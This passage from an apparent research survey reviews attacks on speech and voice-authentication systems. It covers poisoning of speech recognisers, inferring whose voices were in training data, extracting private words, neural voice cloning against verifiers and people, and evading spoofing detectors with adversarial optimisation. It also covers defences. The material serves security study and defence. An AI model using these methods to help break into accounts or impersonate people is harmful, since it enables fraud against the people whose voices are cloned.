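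The 87% success rate comes from 30 attacks on a recogniser of spoken digits. The poisoned frames added up to 25 seconds, or 0.17% of the training audio, though they were spread over about 388 of 8,623 recordings. Accuracy on clean speech was 97.8%, about one percentage point lower than without poison. The attacks succeeded just as often when the victim used a different network, different training settings and recordings of different people. On a set of 35 command words, Aghakhani and colleagues report 80% success in 15 attacks, although their list of individual results shows 11 successes, or 73%.

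When they simulated playing the target recording in three rooms, success fell to between 33% and 73%. They had not optimised for echo.

The poison was audible, with speech only about 1.6 times as powerful as the added noise in the altered frames. Yet 23 listeners transcribed 87% of the poisoned samples with their original labels, so most of the samples would pass a check by ear. Hiding the noise below the threshold of hearing, as in adversarial audio, worked poorly. Even when Aghakhani and colleagues let the noise exceed that threshold by up to 30 dB, the attack's success rate dropped to 43%.

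The attack takes a lot of work for a small result, since each set of poison changes the transcript of only one recording. The networks were also tiny by later standards, with about 100,000 weights. It is unclear whether the method would work on a recogniser trained on thousands of hours of speech, where far more clean examples could weaken the poison's effect.

### Defences against poisoning

A developer can look for poisoned recordings before training. One method, activation clustering, passes the training data through a network and searches for recordings that form a separate group in one of its layers. In tests by Guo and colleagues, it found all of the tones from the clustering attack, which the network represents very differently from speech. It found only 28% of the team's own triggers when they made up 15% of the data, and 8% when they made up 2%.

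They therefore designed a defence against their own attack. The developer computes the dataset's average embedding and removes every recording whose embedding is very close to it, because a trigger derived from all speakers has to lie there. In a test with 50 triggers among 2,550 recordings, this removed all the triggers and no genuine speech. An attacker who expected this defence could move the trigger away from the average, but it would then probably match fewer customers.

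Other defences change the input or the model. Resampling removes ultrasonic triggers, and pruning, which deletes some of the network's units, weakened the emotional trigger without eliminating it. Each defence works against particular triggers, and the developer usually doesn't know which trigger to expect. Aghakhani and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the check can often get around it.

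In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without showing each other their recordings. No one else can check a participant's data, so the participant can use any sounds and labels, even ones a human reviewer would find suspicious.

A limit on failed attempts helps against attacks that try many triggers, but not against MASTERKEY, which needs only one. Asking the caller to repeat a random sentence might help more, because the attacker would have to generate the requested words during the call. However, Guo and colleagues found that models poisoned with one sentence also accepted other sentences in the same artificial voice.

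### Finding out who was in the training data

A trained model can also reveal information about the people whose recordings went into it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether particular data was in the training set. *SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) applies this attack to people instead of individual recordings. It uses a few recordings of a person to infer whether the model was trained on any of that person's speech, even if those particular recordings were not in the training set.

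Chen and colleagues mention non-hostile reasons for asking. Users may want to know whether a company trained on their voices without permission, and companies may want to test a model before releasing it.

The attack works because a network separates speakers better when it has already encountered their voices in training. On VoxCeleb2, for example, an x-vector-style network had an equal error rate of 1.43% on its training speakers and 6.70% on others. The attacker exploits the difference as follows:

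1. Train a substitute verifier on other recordings, so that it is known who was in its training data.
2. For each person, measure how similar their recordings are to each other and how different from other people's. Chen and colleagues used 103 such measurements.
3. Train a small classifier to tell training speakers from others by these measurements.
4. Take the same measurements of the person in question on the real verifier and apply the classifier.

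The attacker can use the similarity scores a service returns instead of the embeddings. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries from 400 to 30 by joining recordings and enrolling many people at once.

With ten recordings per person, none of them used in training, the attack identified on average 10.2% of the training speakers while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. Its usefulness depends on what share of the people checked were in the training data. If 100 out of 10,000 were, the attack would correctly flag about ten people and wrongly flag about ten others, so about half of its identifications would be wrong. If 5,000 were, about 99% would be right.

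These figures apply when the substitute verifier has the same design as the real one and similar training data. In the worst mismatch Chen and colleagues tried, the attack found just over 2% of the training speakers at the same false-alarm rate.

Chen and colleagues suspect that a network memorises speakers less when it has fewer recordings of them. Their attack found between 5.6% and 33.8% of the training speakers on VoxCeleb2, with about 95 training recordings each, and between 1.6% and 10.5% on a Chinese collection with about 16 each. Networks trained to classify speakers also leaked less than networks trained to compare recordings directly, though the difference was clear on only one of the three collections. The attack relies on exact scores, so it should be harder against a verifier that returns only "accept" or "reject".

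All five verifiers that Chen and colleagues trained themselves used neural networks. A Gaussian mixture background model probably reveals less about individuals, because it fits the same bell curves to all speakers and is not trained to tell them apart.

### Recovering words from a recogniser

Knowing that someone's voice was in a training set may do limited harm. In 2022, Amid and colleagues introduced noise masking, an attack that causes a more direct leak by making a speech recogniser output private words from its training recordings. *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models* (2024) deals with the same attack.

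The attacker replaces the sensitive part of an utterance with noise and has the recogniser transcribe the result. For example, if the training data contains "please tell Margaret Hill her results are back", the attacker submits that sentence with noise in place of the name. A recogniser that relied only on the sound would leave a gap or guess at random, but one that has memorised the sentence sometimes outputs "Margaret Hill". A successful attack therefore leaks a real person's data, whereas many tests of memorisation use artificial sentences planted by researchers.

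The original attack required a recogniser trained on both the recording and its transcript. The 2024 paper shows that networks that have had only self-supervised pretraining, which uses no transcripts, can leak too. The attacker carefully fine-tunes the pretrained network on other, transcribed speech to turn it into a recogniser, then applies noise masking. The recogniser can then output words from the pretraining recordings.

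The same paper develops several defences, some based on earlier protections against noise masking and others on methods for preventing data extraction from non-speech models. Developers can also remove names and numbers from the recordings before training, but these are hard to find in pretraining data because it has no transcripts.

An older recogniser could conceivably leak words as well. It contains a separate model of which words tend to follow each other, and if that model was trained on private transcripts, the recogniser might fill a noisy gap with a name from them. It could not do this with untranscribed recordings. A leak from those depends on a network that learns from sound alone and that its developers then share for others to build on.

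## Neural voice cloning against verification systems and people (2018–2026)

An attacker who clones a voice needs some of the victim's speech and a program that synthesizes new sentences in that voice. He doesn't need to tamper with the verifier's training data or see its scores. In 1999, Masuko and colleagues used such a program with one sentence from each customer and got past their verifier more than 70% of the time. Neural networks have since changed how these programs work, how natural their speech sounds and how much skill it takes to use one.

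### Separating the voice from the words

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, describe a cloning system from Google that contains three neural networks:

1. A speaker encoder turns a few seconds of reference speech into an embedding of 256 numbers.
2. A synthesiser takes a text and the embedding, and predicts the mel-band energies of that person saying the text.
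3. A vocoder turns these energies into a waveform, one sample at a time.

If $r$ is the reference recording, $E$ the encoder, $G$ the synthesiser and $V$ the vocoder, the cloned speech is

$$\hat{x}=V\big(G(\text{text},\,E(r))\big)$$

The victim's voice enters only through $E(r)$, so an attacker can change the text as often as he likes and keep the voice.

The encoder is a speaker verification network. Google trained it on 36 million utterances from 18,000 people and then froze its weights. Jia and colleagues then trained the synthesiser to reproduce each recording from its transcript and the encoder's embedding of that same recording. The transcript doesn't specify whether the voice is deep or high, so the synthesiser learns to take that from the embedding.

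This division of labour reduces the need for expensive data, because only the synthesiser requires clean speech with transcripts. The encoder can learn from noisy speech without them. Jia and colleagues measured the benefit with a separate verifier, counting clones as genuine attempts, so a low equal error rate means the clones match the right person. The rate was 16.6% with an encoder trained on 1,200 speakers and 5.1% with one trained on 18,000, compared with 0.9% for real speech. The encoder trained on less data was also a smaller network, which may explain part of the difference. Still, research that improves speaker verification can evidently improve cloning too.

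On one collection of voices, listeners rated the clones 4.20 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.49 for real recordings. They rated the clones' similarity to their targets lower, at 3.28, compared with 4.67 for two recordings of the same person and 2.25 for two different people of the same sex.

Jia and colleagues knew that people might misuse the system, and checked that software could tell its output from real speech. They enrolled ten real voices in a verifier along with a synthetic copy of each, and it told them apart with an equal error rate of 2.86%. The clones typically had a cosine score above 0.6 with the real person and above 0.7 with other clones of that person. This result is less reassuring for a bank, which has enrolled only the customer's real voice. The bank's verifier would compare a clone with that voice alone, and a score of 0.6 may be enough to pass.

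### Continuing a recording

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft system that treats voice cloning as language modeling. The model continues a recording much as other language models continue a text, and it has no separate speaker encoder.

A language model needs units to predict, and VALL-E gets them from a neural codec, a network that compresses audio into codes. The codec divides speech into 75 frames per second and describes each frame with eight codes, each chosen from 1,024 possibilities. Each code after the first approximates the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that a frame were the single number 7.3. If the first set of codes contains the values 0, 5 and 10, the codec chooses the nearest, 5, which leaves 2.3. If the second set contains −2, 0 and 2, it chooses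 2, which leaves 0.3 for the third. A three-second recording becomes 225 frames and 1,800 codes.

The first code of each frame matters most. One network predicts these codes in order:

$$p(c_{:,1}\mid x,\tilde{c}_{:,1})=\prod_t p\big(c_{t,1}\mid c_{<t,1},\,\tilde{c}_{:,1},\,x\big)$$

Here $x$ is the text as a sequence of phonemes, $\tilde{c}_{:,1}$ are the first codes of the victim's recording, and $c_{<t,1}$ are the first codes the network has already generated. A second network predicts the other seven codes one level at a time, handling all frames in parallel.

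To clone a voice, the user gives the network the transcript of a recording of that voice, followed by the new text, and enters the recording's codes as the start of the network's output. The network then continues in the same voice, presumably because the speaker rarely changes partway through a recording in its training data. It was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people, transcribed by automatic speech recognition. Earlier synthesisers were trained on at most about 600 hours.

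VALL-E also carries over the emotion and the echo of the reference recording. An impostor could use this to make a call sound as if it came from the victim's office, although a recording from a noisy café would probably produce a noisy clone.

Wang and colleagues report that, on one dataset, listeners rated VALL-E's speech 0.04 points more natural than real recordings, which is practically a tie. *VALL-E 2* (2024), the paper on its successor, claims "human parity" in its full title. These listener ratings don't show whether a verifier would accept the speech, and Kamel and colleagues leave VALL-E out of their survey, which covers only systems that researchers have tested as attacks.

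### New methods and cheaper ones

| | Synthesis and conversion before neural cloning | Neural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Speech from the victim | One sentence (1999) to 27 minutes (2012) | 3 seconds to 30 minutes, or none if the attacker has a photograph |
| Naturalness | No pitch in the first attack, audible artefacts in many later ones | Close to real speech in developers' own tests, often worse in public copies |
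| Skill | Adapting a model to each victim | Running a public model or paying an online service |
| Live conversation | Converters existed, often with audible artefacts | Better converters, but the attack studies below used speech generated in advance |

The amounts of speech used to clone a voice now and two decades ago overlap more than one would expect. Attackers who want a good likeness may still use many minutes of it. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 seconds to two minutes of speech for GPT-SoVITS, an open system that takes about ten minutes to train on a new voice, and 10 to 30 minutes for the open voice converter RVC. It puts the cost of a voice at about $0.73 with ElevenLabs and $645 with Alibaba's cloud service. Alibaba's service needs 20 to 30 minutes of speech, so the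 paper's figures don't support its claim that commercial systems need less speech than open ones.

Attackers could therefore fool a verifier with a new sentence in the victim's voice before neural cloning, which only made this easier. Cloning a voice from seconds of speech without retraining anything is newer, as is deriving a voice from a photograph.

Attacks in live conversation are harder to classify. A caller using text-to-speech has to type every answer, while one using a voice converter can speak. Voice conversion is an old idea. Neural networks made it sound better, but the attacker generally still chooses the words and their timing.

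An attacker can also fake just part of a sentence. Kamel and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Alali and Theodorakopoulos, who replaced segments of genuine recordings with cloned speech. Genoud and Chollet's spliced passwords of 1999 could contain only sounds the customer had made. Both listeners and verification systems often accepted the partly cloned recordings, though the researchers did not test them in noise.

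### Old and new synthesis against the same verifiers

In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) first repeated an older attack with Festvox, the toolkit used in the 2015 study at Birmingham. They used one male and one female attacker.

| Verifier | Festvox speech accepted, male attacker | Female attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| Gaussian mixture with correction for recording sessions | 98.3% | 96.0% |
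| Microsoft Azure | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Resemblyzer, an open neural verifier | 0.0% | 0.0% |

**The older attack almost always worked on the older verifiers and rarely on the newer ones.** Neural networks therefore seem to have helped defenders first. The evidence is limited because there were only two attackers and the newer verifiers also had far more training data.

Wenger and colleagues then tried two neural systems on 90 target speakers, with ten cloned phrases for each. SV2TTS is a public copy of Jia and colleagues' design, and AutoVC is a voice converter. With its threshold set at its equal error rate, Resemblyzer accepted 50.5% of the SV2TTS phrases for speakers from VCTK, a collection of short read sentences, and 100% for speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. It accepted only 8% and 0% of the AutoVC phrases, respectively.

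They suspect that SV2TTS did so well because its encoder and Resemblyzer had the same training objective. In that case, the synthesiser would reproduce exactly what the verifier measures. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AutoVC uses the same kind of encoder and mostly failed.

Azure accepted 29.5% of the SV2TTS phrases for VCTK speakers and 21.5% for LibriSpeech speakers. For 62.5% of the targets, it accepted at least one phrase out of ten. On VCTK, 47.3% of phrases in women's voices passed, compared with 7.8% of those in men's. Speakers with a non-native accent were harder to clone. When Wenger and colleagues added noise to the reference recordings, no clone passed either verifier, even at the lowest noise level, where the speech was still louder than the noise.

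In tests on WeChat and Amazon's Alexa, 14 volunteers attacked their own accounts by playing cloned recordings of their voices through a loudspeaker about 15 centimetres from the phone. WeChat asks each user to say an eight-digit number that stays the same at every login. Nine of the 14 got in with at least one of six cloned recordings, but on average only 1.33 of the six (22%) worked.

Alexa treated 62% of the cloned commands like real ones, and some of them gave access to private email. In limited tests, it also gave personal data to someone speaking in an entirely different voice, so cloning may not fully explain these results. Wenger and colleagues combine the WeChat and Alexa results into a success rate of 63%, although the WeChat result is a share of people and the Alexa result is a share of commands.

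### Open cloning systems in 2026

Hong and colleagues cloned the voices of 25 men and 25 women who speak Mandarin, using 20 minutes of speech from each. They set their verifier to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors, a far stricter threshold than most earlier experiments used.

| Cloning system | Type | Clones accepted | Average cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.679 |
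| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

If each system's scores follow a bell curve with about the same spread, the threshold would be near 0.58 on these figures. Raising it would not help much, because Hong and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for two real recordings of one person, so the average Bert-VITS2 clone scores like genuine speech. Masuko and colleagues had the same problem in 1999 because the scores of synthetic and genuine speech overlapped.

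The abstract refers to "commercial speaker verification systems" and "very small samples", but the researchers tested an ECAPA network they had trained themselves on VoxCeleb, and 20 minutes is more speech than most people have online. They also didn't play any of the clones through a loudspeaker or over a telephone. The study is good evidence that free software can defeat a modern, strictly tuned verifier, but a particular bank's system may be stronger or weaker.

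### A voice from a photograph

An attacker with no recording of the victim may still have a photograph. *Can I Hear Your Face?* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents Foice, which exploits the partial connection between faces and voices. Sex, age and jaw shape affect both, but the voice also depends on the larynx and nasal cavity, which a photograph doesn't show.

Foice predicts what it can and guesses the rest. One network, trained on videos of about 4,100 celebrities, estimates the part of the speaker embedding that depends on the face, $F_{\text{face}}$. Another network compresses the remaining part into a short list of numbers, kept just short enough to leave out what the face already reveals. For the attack, the software draws these numbers at random and combines them with the face:

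$$F_i=R(z_i,\,F_{\text{face}}),\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

Each $F_i$ is the embedding of a different plausible voice for that face. A synthesiser turns each one into a recording, and the attacker plays the recordings until one works.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 recordings for each of ten volunteers and tried them on the volunteers' WeChat accounts. All ten accounts accepted at least one. On average, 29.7% of the recordings passed, but the rate ranged from 2% for one volunteer to 65% for another.

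This is more serious the more attempts the app allows. Jiang and colleagues say WeChat didn't limit failed logins, while Wenger and colleagues had described a limit of six attempts a day before the app asked for a password. If every attempt has the volunteer's average chance of success, three attempts would open about five of the ten accounts and six would open about seven.

Some of the success has little to do with the face. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues cloned the voices of celebrities of the same sex and about the same age as each volunteer. These clones passed 9.7% of the time and opened seven of the ten accounts. Using the photograph roughly tripled that rate. Lau and colleagues' earlier experiment with imitators also relied on similar voices.

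Jiang and colleagues also tested four verifiers on up to 1,029 people from VoxCeleb. They counted a person as vulnerable if any of the Foice recordings passed, but made only one SV2TTS clone per person.

| Verifier | Threshold | One clone from a recording (SV2TTS) | Any of many Foice recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| iFlytek | 0.6 | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| VGGVox (academic) | 0.6 | 39.6% | 67.6% |
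| DeepSpeaker (academic) | 0.5 | 51.0% | 87.7% |

In the last two rows, a photograph looks more useful than a recording because Foice gets extra attempts. With a single attempt, it succeeded for only 10.9% of people on VGGVox and 29.1% on DeepSpeaker. Kamel and colleagues describe Foice as highly effective against Azure, but at the default threshold it worked for one person in 200.

Azure may have become harder to fool. It accepted 22% to 30% of SV2TTS phrases in Wenger and colleagues' tests, 10% of clones from a public toolkit in Chen and colleagues' 2023 comparison, and 5.5% in Jiang and colleagues' tests. But the last figure comes from celebrity videos with a lot of background noise, and noise had ruined the clones in 2021 too. Foice's output may also be hard for spoofing detectors to recognise as fake because it lacks many of the artefacts they look for, according to *Can Current Detectors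 Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025).

### Deceiving a person

A voice clone may fool a verifier but not people, or people but not a verifier. Wenger and colleagues asked 200 Americans whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. In some pairs, one recording was a clone made with SV2TTS from 30 seconds of speech.

| Voice | Same person | Not sure | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
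| Unfamiliar | 17.3% | 32.7% | 50.0% |
| Heard briefly beforehand | 18.5% | 31.2% | 50.3% |
| Famous | 4.1% | 16.0% | 79.9% |

Wenger and colleagues report that clones of unfamiliar voices fooled about half of the listeners, but this figure includes everyone who was unsure. Only about one in six said the clone and the real speaker were the same person, compared with 91% for two real recordings of an unfamiliar speaker. Listeners were also more suspicious when the survey mentioned fake speech.

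Their second experiment was closer to a real deception. Fourteen computer science students joined a video call with the cameras off, believing it was an interview about privacy. One interviewer spoke normally. The other used cloned speech, played from a tablet, to ask three of the eight questions, including requests to open a website and to type in a student number. All 14 students did both without hesitation.

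Ten of the students had heard beforehand that the second interviewer was ill, which explained the odd voice. The other four had not, and said afterwards that something had seemed off, but none of them objected during the call. One student said that mentioning it would have been an insult.

The circumstances of the call probably mattered more than the cloned voice. Half of the students did not know the second interviewer's voice, so any synthetic voice might have worked on them. The students trusted the call because a real colleague was present and the invitation had come through their own department. The experiment is weak evidence of whether a mother would recognise a clone of her son's voice. The interviewer had also prepared the questions, so the cloned voice never had to answer an unexpected one.

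These listeners heard speech from a public system from before 2021, and newer systems sound better. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks people encounter with synthetic voices, cites recent research in which listeners tended to struggle to tell real speech from synthetic.

### Reported frauds

Kamel and colleagues list three large frauds. In 2019, criminals imitated the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded an executive at a British energy company to transfer €220,000. In 2020, a synthetic voice and forged emails in the name of a company director cost a bank in the United Arab Emirates about $35 million. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a live video call in which several executives were fakes.

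Hong and colleagues mention accounts published in 2025 of voice-cloning scams that cost older people more than $200,000 and of automated calls that used public figures' voices and reached millions of people.

In all three cases, as Kamel and colleagues describe them, criminals persuaded people to send money. The paper presents the cases as proof that weaknesses in voice authentication have led to large-scale fraud, but none of the descriptions mentions a speaker verifier. The cases show that criminals can make money through impersonation, but they don't show that anyone got past a bank's voice check. The one breach of a bank's verifier that Wenger and colleagues mention, at HSBC, involved a human impersonator.

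It is also hard to tell from a victim's account whether the criminals used a clone. The students in the interview experiment accepted a poor imitation because they expected a colleague, and a victim who expects to hear the boss may accept a human impersonator on a bad line. A recording of the call, the criminals' software or a confession would be stronger evidence. Wenger and colleagues say in one place that a scam with a mimicked chief executive, probably the 2019 case, "apparently" used a synthetic voice, but elsewhere they treat this as established. Automated calls to millions of people are easier to examine, because many recipients may have a recording.

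### How companies have responded

Wenger and colleagues reported their results to Microsoft, Amazon and WeChat, but don't describe any changes that followed. At the time, Azure's service had certificates from several international bodies, including one for the payment card industry, but it accepted more than a fifth of the best tool's clones for each of the two main collections of speakers. JP Morgan Chase and HSBC were using voice verification on their telephone lines. Developers have faced some pressure to disclose synthetic voices, and Wenger and colleagues note that Google had to announce when its telephone assistant Duplex was making a call.

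The companies that run verifiers can raise the threshold, limit the number of attempts or ask for something besides the voice. A higher threshold would have stopped many of the Foice recordings, but Jiang and colleagues believe companies keep it low so that customers can log in from noisy places. Limiting attempts inconveniences honest customers less than raising the threshold. It works against Foice, which depends on many guesses, but much less well against Bert-VITS2, whose recordings passed more than four times out of five.

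Hong and colleagues, two of whom work for the Chinese online bank WeBank, conclude that a voice alone is unlikely to protect an account reliably and recommend combining it with other factors. A password or a code sent to the customer's phone doesn't depend on the quality of the clone, although a caller who has already deceived the customer may persuade her to reveal it. Businesses don't seem to be giving up on voice authentication, however. Hong and colleagues cite a forecast that the market will grow from $2.87 billion in 2025 to $15.69 billion in 2032.

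### Cloning compared with adversarial audio

Kamel and colleagues consider cloning the more mature threat because it needs no access to the verifier, while adversarial audio often fails over the air. An attacker can also use the same clone against a bank, a phone and the victim's family. Playback in a room weakens a clone less than it weakens adversarial audio, because the clone resembles the victim in the same broad features that real speech does.

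Some attacks do work over the air. PhyTalker, which adds its changes to live speech, reached a targeted success rate of 85%. An attack from 2025 succeeded 95% of the time with digital audio and 50% of the time through a loudspeaker. In another, which needs no electronics, the attacker speaks through plastic pipes that reshape the voice, and 60% of attempts to impersonate a chosen person succeeded.

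There is also less evidence that cloning works over the air than the comparison suggests. Hong and colleagues used only digital audio, and in the WeChat tests the loudspeaker was right beside the phone. In 2023, Chen and colleagues' adversarial recordings outperformed their clones, though the clones contained audible artefacts.

Cloning can fool both people and machines, whereas adversarial audio leaves the attacker sounding like himself and so doesn't work on an employee or relative who knows the victim. If a clone falls just short of a verifier's threshold, the attacker can add adversarial changes to it. Kamel and colleagues describe one such method, Malacopula, a filter that makes fake speech match the victim's enrolled voice more closely.

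## Detectors of synthetic speech and attacks on them (2019–2026)

A good voice clone can score as high as the customer's own speech, so a bank can't keep it out by raising the verifier's threshold. Vendors such as Nuance therefore add a spoofing detector, a second classifier that separates genuine speech from replayed or synthetic speech, whoever the speaker is (Kassis and Hengartner, *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, 2023).

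Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues (2019), in *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances*, describe a simple version that scores a recording $X$ with two models:

$$D(X)=\log p(X\mid\lambda_{\text{natural}})-\log p(X\mid\lambda_{\text{spoofed}})$$

The detector computes the same log-likelihood ratio as the Gaussian mixture verifier, but with one model of genuine speech by many people and another of fake speech from many programs. Neither model represents the customer's own voice, so the detector accepts any live impostor. The verifier accepts a good clone, so the bank needs both systems.

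Adding a detector to a speaker verifier also blocks more genuine callers. If the verifier rejects 5% of genuine callers and the detector independently rejects 10%, only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% get through.

### The ASVspoof challenges

Early detectors of synthetic speech often failed when the attacker used a vocoder that was not in their training data, and each research team tested on its own recordings. The ASVspoof challenges give all teams the same labelled recordings for training. Teams then score a shared evaluation set whose labels the organisers keep secret.

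| Challenge | Spoofed speech | New in the evaluation set | Best equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Ten synthesisers and voice converters, clean recordings | Five of the ten programs | 1.2%, averaged over the ten programs |
| 2017 | Replayed phone recordings | Most combinations of room, loudspeaker and recorder | 6.7%, all recordings pooled |
| 2019 | Newer synthesis and conversion, with replay as a separate task | 11 of the 13 synthesis and conversion attacks | 0.22%, synthesis and conversion only |
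| 2021 | Similar attacks, sent over telephone lines or compressed | The effects of transmission | 0.82% on the telephone task, from a detector described by Kassis and Hengartner |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | 32 attacks, some with adversarial filters | 16 attacks and new speakers | Ranked by a cost instead |

The percentages don't show whether detectors improved from one challenge to the next, because every row uses different recordings.

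Before the 2015 challenge, the organisers tested the fakes on a good verifier and found that they raised its equal error rate from 2.3% to 36.0% for men and from 2.1% to 39.5% for women. The winning detector, based on Gaussian mixtures, had an error rate of 0.4% on fakes from the five programs in its training data and 2.0% on fakes from the other five. The next four teams' detectors had rates below 0.06% on the familiar programs but 3.9% to 5.3% on the unfamiliar ones, apparently because they had overfitted to their training data.

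Detectors that relied on phase had trouble detecting speech from MaryTTS, a synthesiser that joined pieces of real recordings, probably because the pieces kept much of their natural phase, whereas a vocoder generates its own.

In a 2017 competition, teams trained replay detectors on three combinations of equipment and room, and the organisers tested them on 57. The organisers replayed the original digital files instead of secretly recording the victims, so the simulated attacker had better copies than an eavesdropper usually would. The winning team combined a convolutional network with other classifiers, including Gaussian mixtures. The runner-up's error rate was 12.3%, almost twice the winner's.

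The earlier synthesis challenges used about 100 speakers recorded in a room without echo. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) took speech from a collection with more than 4,000 speakers and many kinds of microphones. Contributors cloned voices from it, tested the clones on substitute verifiers and detectors, and adjusted their programs to fool both. The organisers then put some evaluation recordings through telephone codecs, MP3 or a neural codec. The attacks seriously weakened the baseline systems, but many of the 54 participants' systems did substantially better than the baselines.

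Wang and colleagues also changed how they ranked complete systems. An equal error rate treats both kinds of mistake alike, but a bank cares more about some mistakes than others. They assumed that 5% of login attempts are spoofed, that about 1% come from ordinary impostors, and that accepting a wrong caller costs ten times as much as rejecting a customer. This gives the cost

$$1.58\,P_{\text{customer rejected}}+0.16\,P_{\text{impostor accepted}}+0.84\,P_{\text{spoof accepted}}$$

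A system that accepts everybody has a cost of 1. One that rejects 5% of customers and accepts 2% of ordinary impostors and 10% of spoofs has a cost of 0.079 + 0.003 + 0.084 = 0.166. The formula uses only the final decision, so a team with a good detector still scores badly if the combined system is weak.

### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar speech

A detector learns whatever separates the genuine recordings from the fake ones in its training data. Suppose every fake begins with digital silence and every genuine recording begins with faint room noise. The rule "silence at the start means fake" would classify all the training data correctly. But it would miss every fake from a new generator that adds some noise at the start, and it would reject customers whose phones suppress background noise.

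Real detectors have learned similar rules. They worked better on the 2015 data when developers kept the silent parts, possibly because synthesis and conversion programs replace natural background sound. Sahidullah and colleagues warned that this might be peculiar to that dataset. Kassis and Hengartner later found that removing silence made detectors more likely to reject both genuine and fake recordings. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 removed the silence at the start and end of their evaluation recordings.

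Müller and colleagues (2022) tested generalisation more directly in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* They rebuilt published detectors, trained them on ASVspoof data, and tested them on In-the-Wild, a collection of 37.9 hours of recordings of politicians and celebrities from the internet, a little under half of it fake. Error rates rose by as much as 1,000%, and Müller and colleagues suspected that researchers had tailored their detectors too closely to ASVspoof. The generators, speakers and recording conditions all changed at once, so the test doesn't show which change raised error rates most.

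Recording conditions alone sometimes cause detectors to fail. When Kassis and Hengartner moved 13 detectors from clean audio to telephone calls and adjusted their thresholds, only seven still worked reasonably well. A fourteenth, built on the self-supervised network wav2vec 2.0 and trained on data with added noise and other distortions, did better than all 13.

The problem recurs with new generators, and the voices made from photographs may be one example. Kamel and colleagues, whose survey includes work up to March 2026, still describe detectors as largely reactive.

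### One recording has to pass two tests

Let $S(x)$ be the verifier's score for a recording and $D(x)$ the detector's, with thresholds $\theta_S$ and $\theta_D$. The attacker needs a single recording for which

$$S(x)\ge\theta_S\quad\text{and}\quad D(x)\ge\theta_D$$

If the bank prompts for a sentence, the recording must also contain the right words.

If a hypothetical verifier accepts 80% of voice clones, a detector misses 10% of them, and the two kinds of error are independent, 8% of clones will pass both. Even at that low rate, an attacker with six independent attempts would have a 39% chance of getting in.

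The detector's and verifier's errors may not be independent. If the 100 clones that get past the detector are the most lifelike ones, the verifier may accept them all, and 10% get through. If they get past the detector only because they are noisy, the verifier may reject them all. The share of unaltered clones that pass both systems is therefore between 0% and 10%.

An attacker who optimises for both tests changes the individual rates as well as the overlap. One way to write the search is

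$$\min_\delta\;\max\big(\theta_S-S(x+\delta),0\big)+c\,\max\big(\theta_D-D(x+\delta),0\big)$$

where $c$ balances the two terms. Suppose that after this search the verifier accepts 70% of the recordings and the detector misses 60%. Independence would predict a combined success rate of 42%. But the search looks for recordings that pass both tests, so the same ones tend to pass both, and the rate can be as high as 60%. Nobody can work out the security of such a system by multiplying two error rates that researchers measured separately.

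### Gradient attacks on detectors

In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of automatic speaker verification* (2019), Liu, Wu and colleagues attacked three detectors modelled on entries to the 2019 challenge. They altered the log power spectrum using gradient methods already used to attack speaker verifiers, then reconstructed the audio from the altered spectrum.

| Detector | Before the attack | One gradient step | Ten small steps |
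|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 3.9% | 36.5% | 54.4% |
| Small convolutional network | 6.2% | 34.7% | 73.6% |
| Small residual network | 6.1% | 24.9% | 62.7% |

These are equal error rates for a white-box attacker with a medium limit on how much the recordings can be altered. With a limit five times as high, the rates in the last column rise to between 87% and 93%, so the detectors usually score fake speech as more genuine than real speech. Even at the higher limit, five listeners couldn't tell the altered recordings from the originals.

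But Liu and colleagues don't say whether they altered only the fakes. If they also altered genuine recordings to make them look fake, the rates overstate the threat, since an attacker can't alter a customer's calls. They also didn't check whether the altered fakes still passed a verifier.

Liu and colleagues tested three networks and found that attacks computed on one also worked on the others, especially from the large network to the small ones. Kassis and Hengartner dispute that such transfer is a practical attack, calling it a "myth". The two results may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues' networks all used the same features and training data, while Kassis and Hengartner tried detectors with many different kinds of input.

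Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, found two faults in published attacks on detectors. The attacks changed the spectrum, which left new machine-like artefacts when it was turned back into sound, and they ignored the speaker verifier. Kassis and Hengartner's method started from a clone of the victim's voice and changed the waveform directly. It used a joint loss, with one term to fool the detector and another to preserve the victim's voice. The attacker trained substitutes for the bank's models and relied on recordings that fooled the substitutes also fooling the real ones. They reported a success rate of 93.57% on the most vulnerable combination of systems, and producing a recording took less than five seconds.

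### An attack that needs no copy of the detector

By 2023, Kassis and Hengartner had largely stopped using optimisation in their attacks. They reasoned that detectors of many designs depend on the same few differences between live and synthetic speech. A microphone recording live speech picks up breath, hiss and faint echoes. Synthetic speech often lacks these sounds, has unnaturally empty pauses between words and contains traces of machine noise.

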